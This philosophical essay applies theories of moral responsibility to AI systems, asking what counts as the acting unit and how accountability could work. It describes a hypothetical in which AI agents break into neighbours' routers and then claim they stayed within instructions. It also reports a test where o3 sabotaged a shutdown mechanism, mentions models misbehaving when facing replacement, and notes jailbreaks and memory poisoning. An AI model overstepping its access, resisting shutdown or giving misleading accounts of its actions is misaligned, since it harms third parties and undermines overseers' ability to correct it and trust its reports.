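# What kind of responsibility an AI model could bear, and what that implies for oversight

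## Three kinds of responsibility

Moral responsibility is the relation a person must bear to something they did before others can properly praise or blame them for it. For most of the subject's history, philosophers treated it as part of the problem of free will, asking whether anyone could deserve punishment if earlier events and the laws of nature had fixed every act. More recently, many have argued that the phrase covers several relations: an act can express a person's character, other people can be entitled to ask the person for their reasons, and they can be entitled to blame or sanction the person for how they treated others.

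Philosophers developed these distinctions for human beings, especially people who have some ordinary moral capacities but lack others. The distinctions now also matter for AI systems, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and sometimes cause harm in the process. Anyone judging such harm must decide whether it makes sense to condemn the system, question it, punish it, or turn to the people who built and used it. One of these responses can make sense even if the others do not.

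### Cause and legal liability

Causing a harm is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it, though finding the cause gives an investigator a place to start. A person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect has caused it, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry notes, that leaves open whether anyone should blame them. A young child can also cause an explosion without having the powers that responsibility requires.

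Legal liability and moral responsibility can each exist without the other. Under strict liability, a court can make a company pay for a harm without finding it at fault, while plenty of blameworthy behaviour, such as dropping a friend who has fallen ill, breaks no law. Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, allows that legal punishment may have its own conditions, but she thinks these define legal responsibility and don't affect moral responsibility.

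### From Strawson to Watson's two faces

Most current work on moral responsibility goes back to P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). According to David Shoemaker's *Responsibility* (2020), philosophers before Strawson mostly wanted to know what could justify punishment if determinism were true. Strawson looked instead at what he called reactive attitudes, the feelings with which people respond to one another in ordinary life, such as resentment, gratitude, indignation, guilt and hurt feelings. If someone treads on your foot, you resent it until you learn that he tripped. You were responding to the good or ill will behind the act, which philosophers now call quality of will, and not to whether the laws of nature had fixed the act in advance.

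When people learn that the man tripped, they excuse him for this one act. They exempt someone when they learn something about the person rather than the act, for example that he is a small child or is in the grip of a delusion. They then stop demanding regard from him and take up what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing him as someone to manage, treat or train. Strawson's examples are mostly people whom others exempt in every part of life. Shoemaker (2022), in *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed*, thinks such global exemptions are rare and that local ones are common. For example, people may drop their usual expectations about motivation for someone with clinical depression but keep all their others. He also thinks exemption does harm, since it cuts a person off from fellow-feeling and recognition.

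Local exemptions are hard to reconcile with the view that responsibility is all or nothing. Susan Wolf raised another problem for that view in *Freedom Within Reason* (1990). She criticised "real self" theories, which hold people responsible for whatever flows from their own values but leave out how they acquired those values. If a traumatic childhood has shaped someone's values, Wolf argued, tracing his bad acts to his bad self may establish only a superficial kind of responsibility.

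Gary Watson replied in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) by distinguishing two senses of responsibility. He called one aretaic, after the Greek word for excellence or virtue. In this sense, an act is attributable to a person when it shows what they value and where they stand. Watson denied that this was superficial. If we learn that a colleague is a coward, we learn something important about him, whatever made him one.

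The other face is accountability, which concerns the demands people make on one another and their adverse responses when someone fails to meet them. Because adverse treatment hurts, it has to be fair. On Watson's test, as Levy puts it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, a person is accountable for an act if others can fairly sanction them for it. So the man with the traumatic childhood may be thoroughly cruel and still have a claim to milder treatment, because his circumstances made it overwhelmingly difficult for him to learn to respect the standards he broke.

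### Shoemaker's three kinds

In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), Shoemaker argued that Watson's two kinds of responsibility were not enough. He placed a third between them: answerability, which concerns the reasons a person took to justify what they did. In *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), he rebuilt the scheme on Strawson's idea of quality of will, dividing it into three qualities, each with its own family of emotions. The table follows Talbert's review (2016) of that book.

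| Kind | What it evaluates | What the agent must be capable of | Responses that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Having cares and commitments that acts can express; no grasp of morality needed | Admiration and esteem, or disdain and contempt |
| Answerability | Judgment about reasons | Seeing the reasons for acting otherwise, and weighing them | Pride and approval, or regret and disapproval |
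| Accountability | Regard for other people | Empathy: taking another's point of view as a source of reasons, or feeling what they feel | Gratitude, or anger, resentment and guilt |

An agent is answerable for an action only if she can say why she did it instead of something else, which takes more than having acted for a reason. So she must have been able to see the reasons for the alternative. If she could not, she did not choose against it, and she has no rejected option to look back on with regret.

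Accountability rests on a view about what anger is for. Shoemaker thinks anger at a slight communicates a demand that the offender take up the point of view of the person he slighted. There is no point in making that demand of someone who cannot do so.

A person can have one of these capacities without the others. Shoemaker suggests that some people at the high-functioning end of the autism spectrum can weigh reasons against one another but have trouble with empathy, which would make them answerable without being accountable. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may judge moral questions poorly but still be able to feel what she has done to somebody, which would make her accountable without being answerable.

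### The friend and the swindler

A friend who has been on time for fifteen years leaves you waiting alone at a planned meeting because she passed a cinema and felt like going in. Nothing she has long cared about explains it. It would be a mistake to conclude that she is unreliable or to think less of her as a person, so the act is not attributable to her in Shoemaker's sense. She is still answerable for it, because she knew the reasons to come, you can ask why she chose the film instead, and if she has no good answer, regret is the fitting response. She is also accountable, because leaving you there was a slight and she can appreciate what it was like for you to wait. Talbert reports from the book that an act on a whim can show a lack of regard without showing anything about character.

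Samuel Reis-Dennis defends a similar view with the example of a visitor who smashes a sculpture at an exhibition opening for fun. The artist's fury is fitting, and Reis-Dennis argues that philosophers who tie responsibility to self-disclosure have overestimated how much blame responds to agents and underestimated how much it responds to actions.

Small changes to the story would change the verdict. If a car had hit your friend on the way, she would have an excuse, and none of the three kinds of responsibility would apply, even though you sat alone because she didn't come. The case is harder if she forgot. Smith uses the example of a forgotten birthday to argue that people regularly hold one another responsible for lapses that nobody chose, because forgetting something often shows how little it mattered to the person. But one lapse in fifteen years is weak evidence that seeing you mattered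 little to your friend.

Psychopathy gives a different pattern. Researchers measure this clinical construct with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, on which twenty traits are each scored from 0 to 2 and the conventional threshold is around 30 points. Sinnott-Armstrong's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* lists superficial charm, pathological lying and impulsivity among these traits. The most important trait for his argument is a profound lack of empathy, remorse or guilt.

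A person with psychopathy can be responsible for a wrong in two senses but not a third, according to Shoemaker (2011), quoted in Meyer's *Flavors of Responsibility* (2016). If such a man cons a widow out of her savings, the fraud is attributable to him because it shows that he is manipulative and cruel, and contempt is a fitting response. He is answerable for it because he can explain why he picked her and why he moved the money on a Friday. But to resent him is to demand that he appreciate what he did to her. If her suffering cannot matter to him, he cannot meet that demand, so he is not accountable.

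By 2015 he had become less sure of the first two. He wondered whether people who care so shallowly about anything have a deep self for their acts to express, and decided that on balance they do. His verdict on answerability was mixed. The swindler can weigh one bank against another, but he never saw the widow's loss as a reason to leave her alone, so his answerability is doubtful where other people's interests are at stake. Only the exemption from accountability was unchanged.

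The psychological evidence on this is mixed. Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators gave prisoners a priming task, in which a word such as "murder" should trigger an automatic negative response within a second, too fast to fake easily. Prisoners low in psychopathy showed the effect. In those high in psychopathy, it was much reduced or absent for moral wrongs, although they responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong infers that they can state moral rules without appreciating them. But in a 2013 review, which Meyer discusses, he and Jana Schaich Borg found no good evidence of severe defects in psychopaths' moral cognition and suggested that psychopaths may make normal moral judgments without being moved by them.

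The difference matters in Shoemaker's scheme because a fault confined to feeling threatens only accountability, while a fault in seeing moral reasons also threatens answerability. On either reading, exempting the man from blame does not mean that others must leave him alone. Sinnott-Armstrong wants courts to confine such offenders securely and treat them instead of punishing them like ordinary criminals.

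Talbert doubts the exemption itself. People are angry at the dead, and at committed mafiosi and slave-owners whom they have no hope of reaching. If that anger is apt, then perhaps blame does not have to reach its target, and the swindler can fairly be blamed after all. Shoemaker can reply that the mafioso may keep a dormant capacity for empathy. The dead are harder for him to explain, although they too could once have understood what they were doing. Neither example quite covers a wrongdoer who never had the capacity. For that case Talbert has to rely on the plausible thought that unjustifiable cruelty from another intelligent being is enough to make a kind of anger fitting.

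### One kind or three

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon tied responsibility to attitudes that are sensitive to a person's judgments about reasons, and Smith developed the idea further. Shoemaker objected in his 2011 paper that this approach treats attributability and answerability as the same thing and neglects accountability.

Shoemaker used the example of a serial killer's mother to argue that attributability and answerability are distinct. She sincerely judges her son to be worthless but still cares about him. Her care is attributable to her because it reveals a lot about who she is, but asking her to justify it would be pointless because it does not rest on reasons. To argue that accountability is a further kind of responsibility, he described a married couple, George and Martha. In one story, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary, missing her hints that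 she dislikes them, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker took her to be holding George responsible in two different senses, the first concerned with her hopes for the marriage and the second with its basic demands.

Smith replies, in a paper that borrows Shoemaker's title, that answerability is the only kind of responsibility. On her view, being responsible for something means being open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. Nobody is responsible for their height, since "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation. The agent need not have thought through her reasons at the time or remember them now, as long as she had reasons that others can reasonably expect her to defend.

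Smith does not accept that the mother cares for no reason. A woman who gave the boy up at birth would presumably not feel the same care, which suggests that the mother treats the years they shared as a reason to care. Smith concedes that she cannot prove this and that examples will not settle the matter. Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, takes a different approach and argues that the mother is answerable because the question "why?" applies to her, even though she has no answer. It makes no sense to ask a puppy to justify destroying a couch, but it can make sense to ask a person "why?" even when the honest reply is that there was no reason.

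Smith has a stronger argument. In 2011 Shoemaker held that a trait is attributable to a person if it underlies and helps to explain her motives and attitudes in moral matters. Obsessive-compulsive disorder meets that definition. Yet nobody who knows a woman has the disorder would call her a coward for staying indoors out of fear of contamination, and anyone who had done so would take it back on learning of it. Smith concludes that calling someone a coward already presupposes that she can answer for the attitude behind her behaviour. This is a stronger objection to the 2011 definition than to Shoemaker's later book, which excludes behaviour that is merely compulsive and does not express what the agent cares about. Shoemaker can then reply that "coward" doesn't apply because the compulsion fails his own test of character, whether or not the woman can answer for it.

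Smith seems to have the stronger argument about George and Martha. She imagines that Martha finally snaps about the carnations, with real resentment. Nothing about George has changed, so it would be odd if her outburst had moved him from one kind of responsibility to another. The affairs are just much worse than the flowers. Meyer accepts this and looks for a better example, in which a stranger smashes your car window. You run up shouting "What are you doing?", and then you see that your kitten was dying of heat inside. You asked the stranger for reasons, but you won't blame them. Smith can agree with this, since she never held that everyone who is answerable has done something wrong.

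The dispute affects how we judge what Shoemaker calls marginal agents, people who seem open to some of these responses and not to others. Shoemaker can hold that contempt for the swindler is appropriate but resentment is not. Smith asks only whether the fraud reflects the man's own evaluation of reasons, so that it makes sense to demand that he justify it. If it does, any response from disappointment to open reproach is available in principle, and how far to go depends on the seriousness of the wrong, the critic's relationship to him and the critic's own standing. If it does not, contempt is as inappropriate as resentment, and calling him "cruel" is the same sort of description as calling him "compulsive".

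Talbert, whose view is close to Smith's, thinks the swindler is over the threshold, because by ignoring the widow's interests he expresses a judgment that they do not count. Meyer suspects that people like the swindler make no such judgment and have never thought about the matter.

An investigator can ask the three questions separately without first deciding who is right. If Smith is right, the answers should agree, and any disagreement between them is a sign that someone has misread the case.

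### Why AI models are hard cases

Three terms need defining before we apply the same questions to a machine. A model is the trained set of numerical weights, in one released or internal version. An instance is one run of that model, with its own context and transcript, and many instances can run at once. "Agent" has so far meant anyone who acts, but in AI it has the narrower meaning of a model combined with instructions, tools, permissions and sometimes stored memory, so that it can act.

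Philosophers have begun to apply the literature on responsibility to machines, for example in Daniel Tigard's "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021). This is difficult for two reasons. First, the thing that acted may no longer exist when someone asks for its reasons, because an instance often ends with its task. Whether anything that remains counts as the same wrongdoer depends on contested theories of machine identity. Second, it is unclear what would count as a sanction for an AI model. A fine requires someone with their own money, prison requires someone who would miss their freedom, and resentment, if Shoemaker is right, is addressed to someone who can feel its force. Neither problem arises with the swindler, who doesn't respond to resentment but is still the same man at his trial and would rather not go to prison.

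## Identifying what acted

Before anyone can judge an act, they have to identify what performed it. This is usually easy with people, because a person has the same body at the trial as during the act. With an AI system, an investigator can have detailed logs of an incident and still not know which thing to judge.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. The Claude app on your phone offers to speed up your slow internet, and you tap "Yes". An agent called Claude 6.1-Agent makes seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, others consult a service built on GPT-7, and a cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents probes your router and looks for nearby access points. Alexa, which runs the house, coordinates with them. Twenty minutes later it announces a possible 60% improvement and offers you the technical details, which you decline.

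Three months later, the FBI comes to your door. Your home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. One or more AI agents found a weakness in how the routers were set up, entered default passwords and used the access points where those passwords worked. This isn't exactly hacking, but it is still a felony under US law.

You ask Claude to investigate. It finds that the Qwen agents consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service, and passed the data to the Claude and GPT agents, which worked out the new configurations together. Something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, and nobody says it is theirs. MeshBoost says its AIs only relay what users provide. Alexa, Claude and GPT all report that they stayed within your instructions, and the Qwen agents shut down months ago.

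The Claudes alone in this story could count as one AI actor, since they all started out identical, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. The count affects what an investigator can sensibly do next. If the eighteen are one agent, the investigator can question the culprit by questioning any surviving copy, but if they are separate agents, most of them are at best witnesses.

### What each candidate keeps

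At least six things could be the wrongdoer, and they differ in what is left of them after the act. Two of them, the weights and the version, are easy to confuse. The weights are a file of numbers, while a version is what a developer releases, names, updates and eventually retires.

| Candidate | What it keeps after the act | What happens when the task ends |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The tendencies that training produced, but no trace of the act | Nothing; the file is the same as before |
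| Model version | The same tendencies, plus any logs the developer holds | It stays in service until the developer updates or retires it |
| Instance | Its context and transcript and, while it runs, its internal state | It stops, though the transcript survives if someone saved it |
| Trained persona | A recognisable pattern of values and habits, but no record of the act | It can reappear in other runs of the model |
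| Agent with stored memory | Notes, open tasks, permissions and passwords | It carries on to the next task |
| Group of cooperating agents | Messages and shared files, often spread over several companies' systems | Its members stop at different times, and the group may never form again |

The hardware is a poor candidate for what acted, because one conversation can pass through data centres in several states and one chip can serve many conversations at once. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. According to *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors*, he compares this entity to the shopping cart on Amazon's website, which is real and lasting to the shopper even though machines around the world take turns running it.

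Jonathan Birch thinks that only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little to make a continuing individual. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reply that much more carries over. A model stores sets of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes, and later steps search them for relevant information. By the 101st token, each prediction in Meta's Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, because 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers link to each of the 100 tokens before it.

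Some of what carries over looks like an intention. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line, and it steered the words that followed. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those words but not the plan, and might end the line with "lifelong habit" instead.

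This seems to answer Birch for a single conversation, at least if what matters is how much information passes between steps. It also means that most of what was going on inside an instance can be recovered from the transcript, but only with the same model's weights. When a conversation moves to another server, the company usually doesn't send the stored numbers, because they take a lot of storage and bandwidth. The new server runs the same model over the transcript and rebuilds them almost exactly.

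A persona need not coincide with a single instance of a model. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable, reidentifiable profile of dispositions, which one can read as a character with beliefs and values. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to drop its trained restrictions) can make a single instance switch personas partway through a conversation. On one of the views they take seriously, the candidate mind is only the part of the conversation in which one persona was active. On another, it includes every part of every conversation in which that persona is active, across all instances of the model.

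Recognising a character is weak evidence about what acted. Loi's *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that a human parodist or another model can produce text that is recognisably Claude's, and that Claude can follow an instruction to sound like something else. The messages from build 3847.20b could be full of Claude's habits and still come from a different system, and the name is even weaker evidence. An investigator also cannot settle the boundary of what acted by asking the model, because a model's accepting a picture of what it is would not make that picture true. Loi describes experiments by Douglas and colleagues on whether models can take up any of six such pictures, including the weights, the single instance and the whole collective.

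### Locke's forensic person

The idea that responsibility needs a special kind of unit is over three hundred years old. In *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke distinguished being the same living body from being the same person. He defined a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places, and held that it is the same person as far back as it is conscious of its past actions. If a prince's soul, with all its memories, entered a cobbler's body, the neighbours would take the man for the cobbler. But Locke thinks everyone can see that he would be the same person as the prince, and "accountable only for the prince's actions".

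Locke called "person" a "Forensick Term", meaning a legal term. In the passage Brewminate quotes, he says it is used to assign actions and their merit, and applies only to agents "capable of a Law, and Happiness and Misery". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ethical implication is that others can justly hold you to account only for acts to which your present consciousness extends.

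Blame requires something that persists over time, because whoever is blamed now must be the one who acted earlier. Promises require this too, since whoever has to keep a promise later must be the one who made it. Suppose an instance apologises for using the contractor's network, promises never to do it again, and then ends. The next instance starts from the same weights but has no record of the promise, so it is unclear who is bound by it.

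Locke also asked why one thinking being might not remember, as its own doing, something that another had done. He could find nothing in the nature of things to rule this out, and relied on the goodness of God, who would not mislead people about "that consciousness which draws reward or punishment with it". Language models make the problem much worse, because anyone can give a fresh instance such a memory in seconds by pasting in a transcript. The instance then has a first-person record of acts it never performed, or that never happened at all. A Lockean investigator therefore has to check both that the instance takes the act as its own and that the record came from the run that did it. Memory was also not enough for Locke, who held that a person must be able to follow a law and to be happy or miserable.

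### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identity links an AI system's act to a human being, and they compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Thick identity picks out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals of its own.

A version of the home-network story with a culprit shows how hard even thin identity can be to establish. A user jailbreaks an instance of GPT-7 and tells it to build a network of hijacked machines by offering home "optimisation" services. It starts fifteen Qwen agents to help, and these set a trap for an innocent Claude. Anyone who looked only at the signature on the approved route would pursue the wrong company. In another version nobody means any harm, and a Claude subagent assumes that the routers are open to the public. Perhaps a human was careless, but nobody can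 assess that until they know which agent made the mistake and who sent it. Everyone who builds or uses agents risks liability, so they all have some reason to prefer that agents' actions stay hard to trace. Starting a new instance is also far easier than stealing a human identity.

Arbel and colleagues argue for going further and identifying the agent. They compare failing to do so to a law that held Walmart liable for an employee's murderous rampage but left the employee alone. The employee knows his own plans and can easily stop himself, so the law should give him a reason to. Arbel and colleagues think incentives will also work on AI agents, which pursue goals and adjust when one route becomes less favorable. This part of the argument does not require the agents to be conscious.

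Incentives work only if they reach the right target. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if each twin is content so long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to everything while Betty carries on, and only punishing both will work. The law should therefore count the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, because they share a goal only in the second.

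The same goes for the eighteen Claudes. If they all share one goal, penalising one copy leaves the rest still pursuing it. If each cares only about its own subtask, penalising the other seventeen does not affect the one that approved the route.

Evidence on how models treat their copies is limited. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models' self-interest extends to their copies. That may be right, but the added sentence could also just have cued a familiar story about a machine fighting for its life.

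Thick identity faces other obstacles. Agents from different companies work together, some agents last minutes and others years, and a developer can replace the parts of an agent one by one. Two instances may also behave alike while pursuing different goals, and nobody can yet read those goals reliably from the weights. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal remedy, a company that humans own and AI agents run, which would give the law a fixed target regardless of what happens inside it.

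### Which candidate fits which responsibility

Something may still be responsible in some sense after the instance is gone, because the three kinds of responsibility depend on different things continuing to exist.

Attributability has few requirements. We can call a tyrant cruel even after he is dead and can't hear the judgment. If Claude 6.1 tends to treat an unlocked network as permission to enter, that disposition is in the weights before, during and after the incident, and investigators can look for it by running the model again. The natural thing to attribute the conduct to is the trained persona in a particular model version. Unlike a human's character, it is shared by all eighteen copies and by every other user's instance, including those that have never accessed a router. Anyone deciding whether to keep using the model needs to know about that shared disposition.

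Two cases don't fit this neatly. In the first, an agent with stored memory may have picked up the habit from its own notes, so the character belongs to the agent and a fresh instance won't show it. In the second, perhaps no single agent in the home network was reckless. One found the access points, another assumed they were public and a third approved the route. "Reckless" might then describe only the group, as it can describe a committee of individually careful people, and testing for it would require running all the agents together again.

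For answerability, the instance is the best candidate, because it had the evidence in front of it and took one route over another. It doesn't have to be still running. On Smith's view, a person can be answerable for reasons she no longer remembers, and an investigator with the complete transcript and the same weights can reopen the conversation and ask about the choice. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether an instance rebuilt after an interruption is the old one or a new one with a reconstructed past. They are discussing moves between servers, but the mechanism seems to be the same whether the gap lasts a second or three months.

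The answer might not be true, and the record has to be complete. If the investigator lacks the system prompt or the tool outputs, they will be questioning something that never faced the original choice. If nobody kept the Qwen agents' transcripts, a new Qwen instance could only describe what a Qwen model would probably have done.

Lack of persistence is a particular problem for accountability. Blame and sanctions need a unit that both acted and bears the consequence. An ordinary instance, like the one that approved the route, acts and then stops, so it can't bear the consequence. The weights remain, but retraining them changes every future instance, nearly all of which would have had nothing to do with the incident. Retraining may be a sensible repair, but it is hard to see it as holding the wrongdoer to account.

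One could reply that an agent can be responsible for what a different agent did, though most philosophers have assumed otherwise. Jeff Sebo's *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) argues that our ordinary practices already make people responsible for actions they didn't perform, and considers the theory that each agent lasts only a few seconds. If that were true of human beings, your present self might still have to answer for what an earlier self did this morning.

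This weakens the objection from persistence, though I don't think it carries over easily to separate instances.

It seems fair to hold people responsible for what they did earlier because they share memories, plans and concern for the future with their earlier selves. Two instances of a model have the same weights but share no memories, plans or concerns from the task, so this reason doesn't support holding one responsible for what the other did.

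### Lasting memory and preserved models

By 2026 many agents carry state from one task to the next, although much of the discussion above assumes that they start afresh. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) contrasts a bare model, which maps a prompt to a response and keeps nothing, with an agent that runs the model in a loop and accumulates state. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems whose behaviour depends on what they retained from earlier work, such as a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks. It counts open commitments, permissions, passwords and audit records as retained state, along with memories.

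An agent like this comes much closer to meeting the requirements for accountability. The agent that used the contractor's network in March would still exist in June, with a record of what it did and permissions that somebody could revoke. This doesn't settle whether losing those permissions would matter to the agent.

But stored memory is a less secure basis for identity than a human past. Ding and colleagues warn that an attacker can plant a false memory in one session that takes effect long after the attacker has left, so an agent may act on a "lesson" it never learned. An operator can also keep the memory but replace the model with a newer one. Beckmann and Butlin would say that a new mind has taken over, while Chalmers, who ties the individual to the thread of a conversation, can allow that the old one continues. The replacement makes an investigator's job harder, because the memory still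 contains the record of the act, but much of the character that produced it was in the old weights.

The tools for identifying what acted are immature. Across 435 works, Ding and colleagues found more attention to accumulating and retrieving state than to governing or repairing it, and they call rollback the rarest capability. An investigator may be able to read an agent's memory but not tell who wrote it.

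Developers' promises to keep old models help with a different part of the problem. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and record their preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other labs.

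When Anthropic retires a model, it normally ends public access but keeps the weights, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but left available to paying users, and to others on request, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company did not commit to doing the same for every model.

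OpenAI has been withdrawing GPT-4o in stages. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 and set 23 October as the date for withdrawing the earliest version from its developer service, where other versions remain available. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign to save the model, describes a user's proposal that OpenAI release the weights of retired models as an archive.

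If a model's weights are preserved, investigators can test its dispositions years after an incident and reopen a transcript with the model that wrote it. Outside investigators would also need access to the weights, which a promise to store them does not provide. Anthropic's promise covers weights and interviews, but does not mention the transcripts of ordinary instances or the memories of agents that customers build. Without those, investigators could have the right model but nothing to ask it about.

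Preserving a model's weights does less to supply a unit that can bear consequences. Anthropic adopted the policy partly because some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Arbel and colleagues object that keeping the weights will reassure an agent only if the weights share its goals, and they may not if the real agent is an instance or a swarm. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026) quotes a passage from Claude Opus 4 that dwells on conversations becoming fewer and then stopping, which storing the weights does not prevent. The passage is only one piece of generated text, and Starlight reports that newer models show much less aversion to retirement.

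Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, set a higher standard for preservation. They argue that switching off a hypothetical future system that qualifies as a person is reversible, on many leading theories of identity, if someone stores both its weights and its state. For the agent in the home network, that would mean keeping the model, its transcript, its memory and its unfinished tasks.

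## Judging whether an act expresses the model's character

Once an investigator knows which version of a model acted, they can ask whether the act is attributable to it. For people, Shoemaker ties attributability to cares and commitments. The equivalent in a model would be a lasting disposition that favours some outcomes over others and helps to explain the act. An agent that emails a customer's records to a stranger because a software fault garbled the address shows no such disposition. An agent that regularly sends out private records when that finishes a task sooner may have one.

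### Keshet's argument that models have no commitments

Some philosophers and engineers think that no language model could meet this requirement, however consistently it behaves. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues from four premises that language models cannot bear moral responsibility at all.

His first premise is that responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to things. You can blame someone who deliberately deceives you, because he has committed himself to a course of action, which someone who hurts you during an epileptic seizure has not done.

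Most of the argument rests on the second premise, which gives two requirements for commitment. The first is intrinsic intentionality, which means having states that are about something and that mean something to the agent itself. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken. A thermometer showing the wrong temperature is only faulty, because its reading is about the temperature only in that people read it that way. The second requirement is a capacity for self-attributed action, which means the agent can take an act as its own and later stand by it or disown it, as a person can with a promise.

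Keshet's third premise is that this kind of agency is the free will needed for responsibility. He requires only that agents act for reasons and own what they do, not that human choices be exempt from the laws of nature.

The fourth premise is that language models have neither capacity. A model turns a sequence of tokens into a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one, often with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Keshet argues that this randomness makes the actions less predictable but doesn't give them an author. He also argues that training teaches a model the statistics of language and nothing about what words refer to. He thinks the same is true of models that write out their reasoning, since they produce that reasoning in the same way. A model may write that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking one,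 with no capacity to reconcile the two.

Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, but the model assigns the probabilities before the draw. If one model gives a 0.8 probability to deleting a file and another gives 0.02, that difference does not come from the randomness, and it is where a disposition would be found. Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training. That is true when a model learns to predict existing text, but developers then commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Reinforcement learning is a more likely source of goal-like dispositions, though it doesn't show that anything means something to the model.

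Keshet faces a harder problem because he allows that intrinsic intentionality can be physical. If so, human brains have it even though a neuroscientist could describe every cell without mentioning meaning, so an equally mechanical description of a model can't show that the model lacks it. He needs to say what brains have that models don't. His best candidate is contact with the world through the senses and action, which he thinks text-trained models lack and models that process images and sound have only weakly. This point is serious, but it has less force against an agent that runs code, sees the result and tries again.

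Keshet's second premise may also require more than attributability does. It requires the capacity to own or disown an act, which sounds like part of answerability. Watson's cowardly colleague is a coward even if he never admits it to himself. Keshet could correctly reply that the colleague still has the capacity to admit it, but it isn't obvious that this capacity is what makes him a coward.

### The functional view

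On the functional view, a state counts as a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in producing behaviour. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies this view to AI and sets three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, meaning it acts on something like beliefs and desires. It must have alternatives to choose from. It must also control its actions, meaning its own beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

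List defines "making the difference" with two tests. Suppose you raise your arm to vote yes in a committee. Your intention made the difference if you would have kept your arm down without that intention, and if you would still have raised your arm in similar circumstances whenever you had that intention.

List builds on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. List treats a good explanation of this kind as evidence that the agency is real, much as good explanations that mention gravity are evidence of gravity, whereas Dennett sometimes wrote as though being predictable in this way were all there is to being an agent. List can therefore exclude a thermostat, because a simpler explanation of it works just as well. He thinks moral responsibility requires moral cognition in addition to his conditions. Attributability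 doesn't require moral cognition, so a system that met List's conditions and had reasonably lasting desires would come close to having a character in Shoemaker's sense.

Other recent work takes a similar line. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines an AI system's "own morality" by what the system can do, such as deriving and revising principles, and explicitly not by whether it feels anything. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites research concluding that language models' preferences already form coherent value systems. Keshet responds that treating a system as if it had beliefs helps people predict it but doesn't make those beliefs mean anything to the system. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are more cautious than either side. They accept that a model's performance can support "as-if" talk of goals and memory, but hold that each stronger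 claim about its mind needs its own evidence.

Keshet has to defend the premise that nothing counts as a commitment unless it means something to whoever has it, and he needs to explain how anyone could tell whether it does. Supporters of the functional view have to defend the premise that anything that functions as a care is one, even if nothing matters to the system, which is not easy to accept. Their view also requires models to have dispositions stable enough to function this way, which experiments can test. The results would be useful even to someone who agrees with Keshet, because a model that tends to break into networks will probably do it again, whether or not anyone calls that its character.

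### Values that somebody else put there

Even if a model has values, its designers put them there, and Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that this excuses it from responsibility for acting on them. He compares two ways one person, X, might use another, Y, to hurt a third. In the first, X secretly blocks every option that would spare the victim, but Y freely picks one of the harmful options that remain. Y can still be responsible, because this may be what he wanted to do. In the second, X plants beliefs and desires in Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything else. Y again does what he wants, but he is not responsible. The philosopher Robert Kane called this covert nonconstraining control. Courtenage thinks designing a machine has the same effect, because the design fixes both what the machine seeks and how it pursues it.

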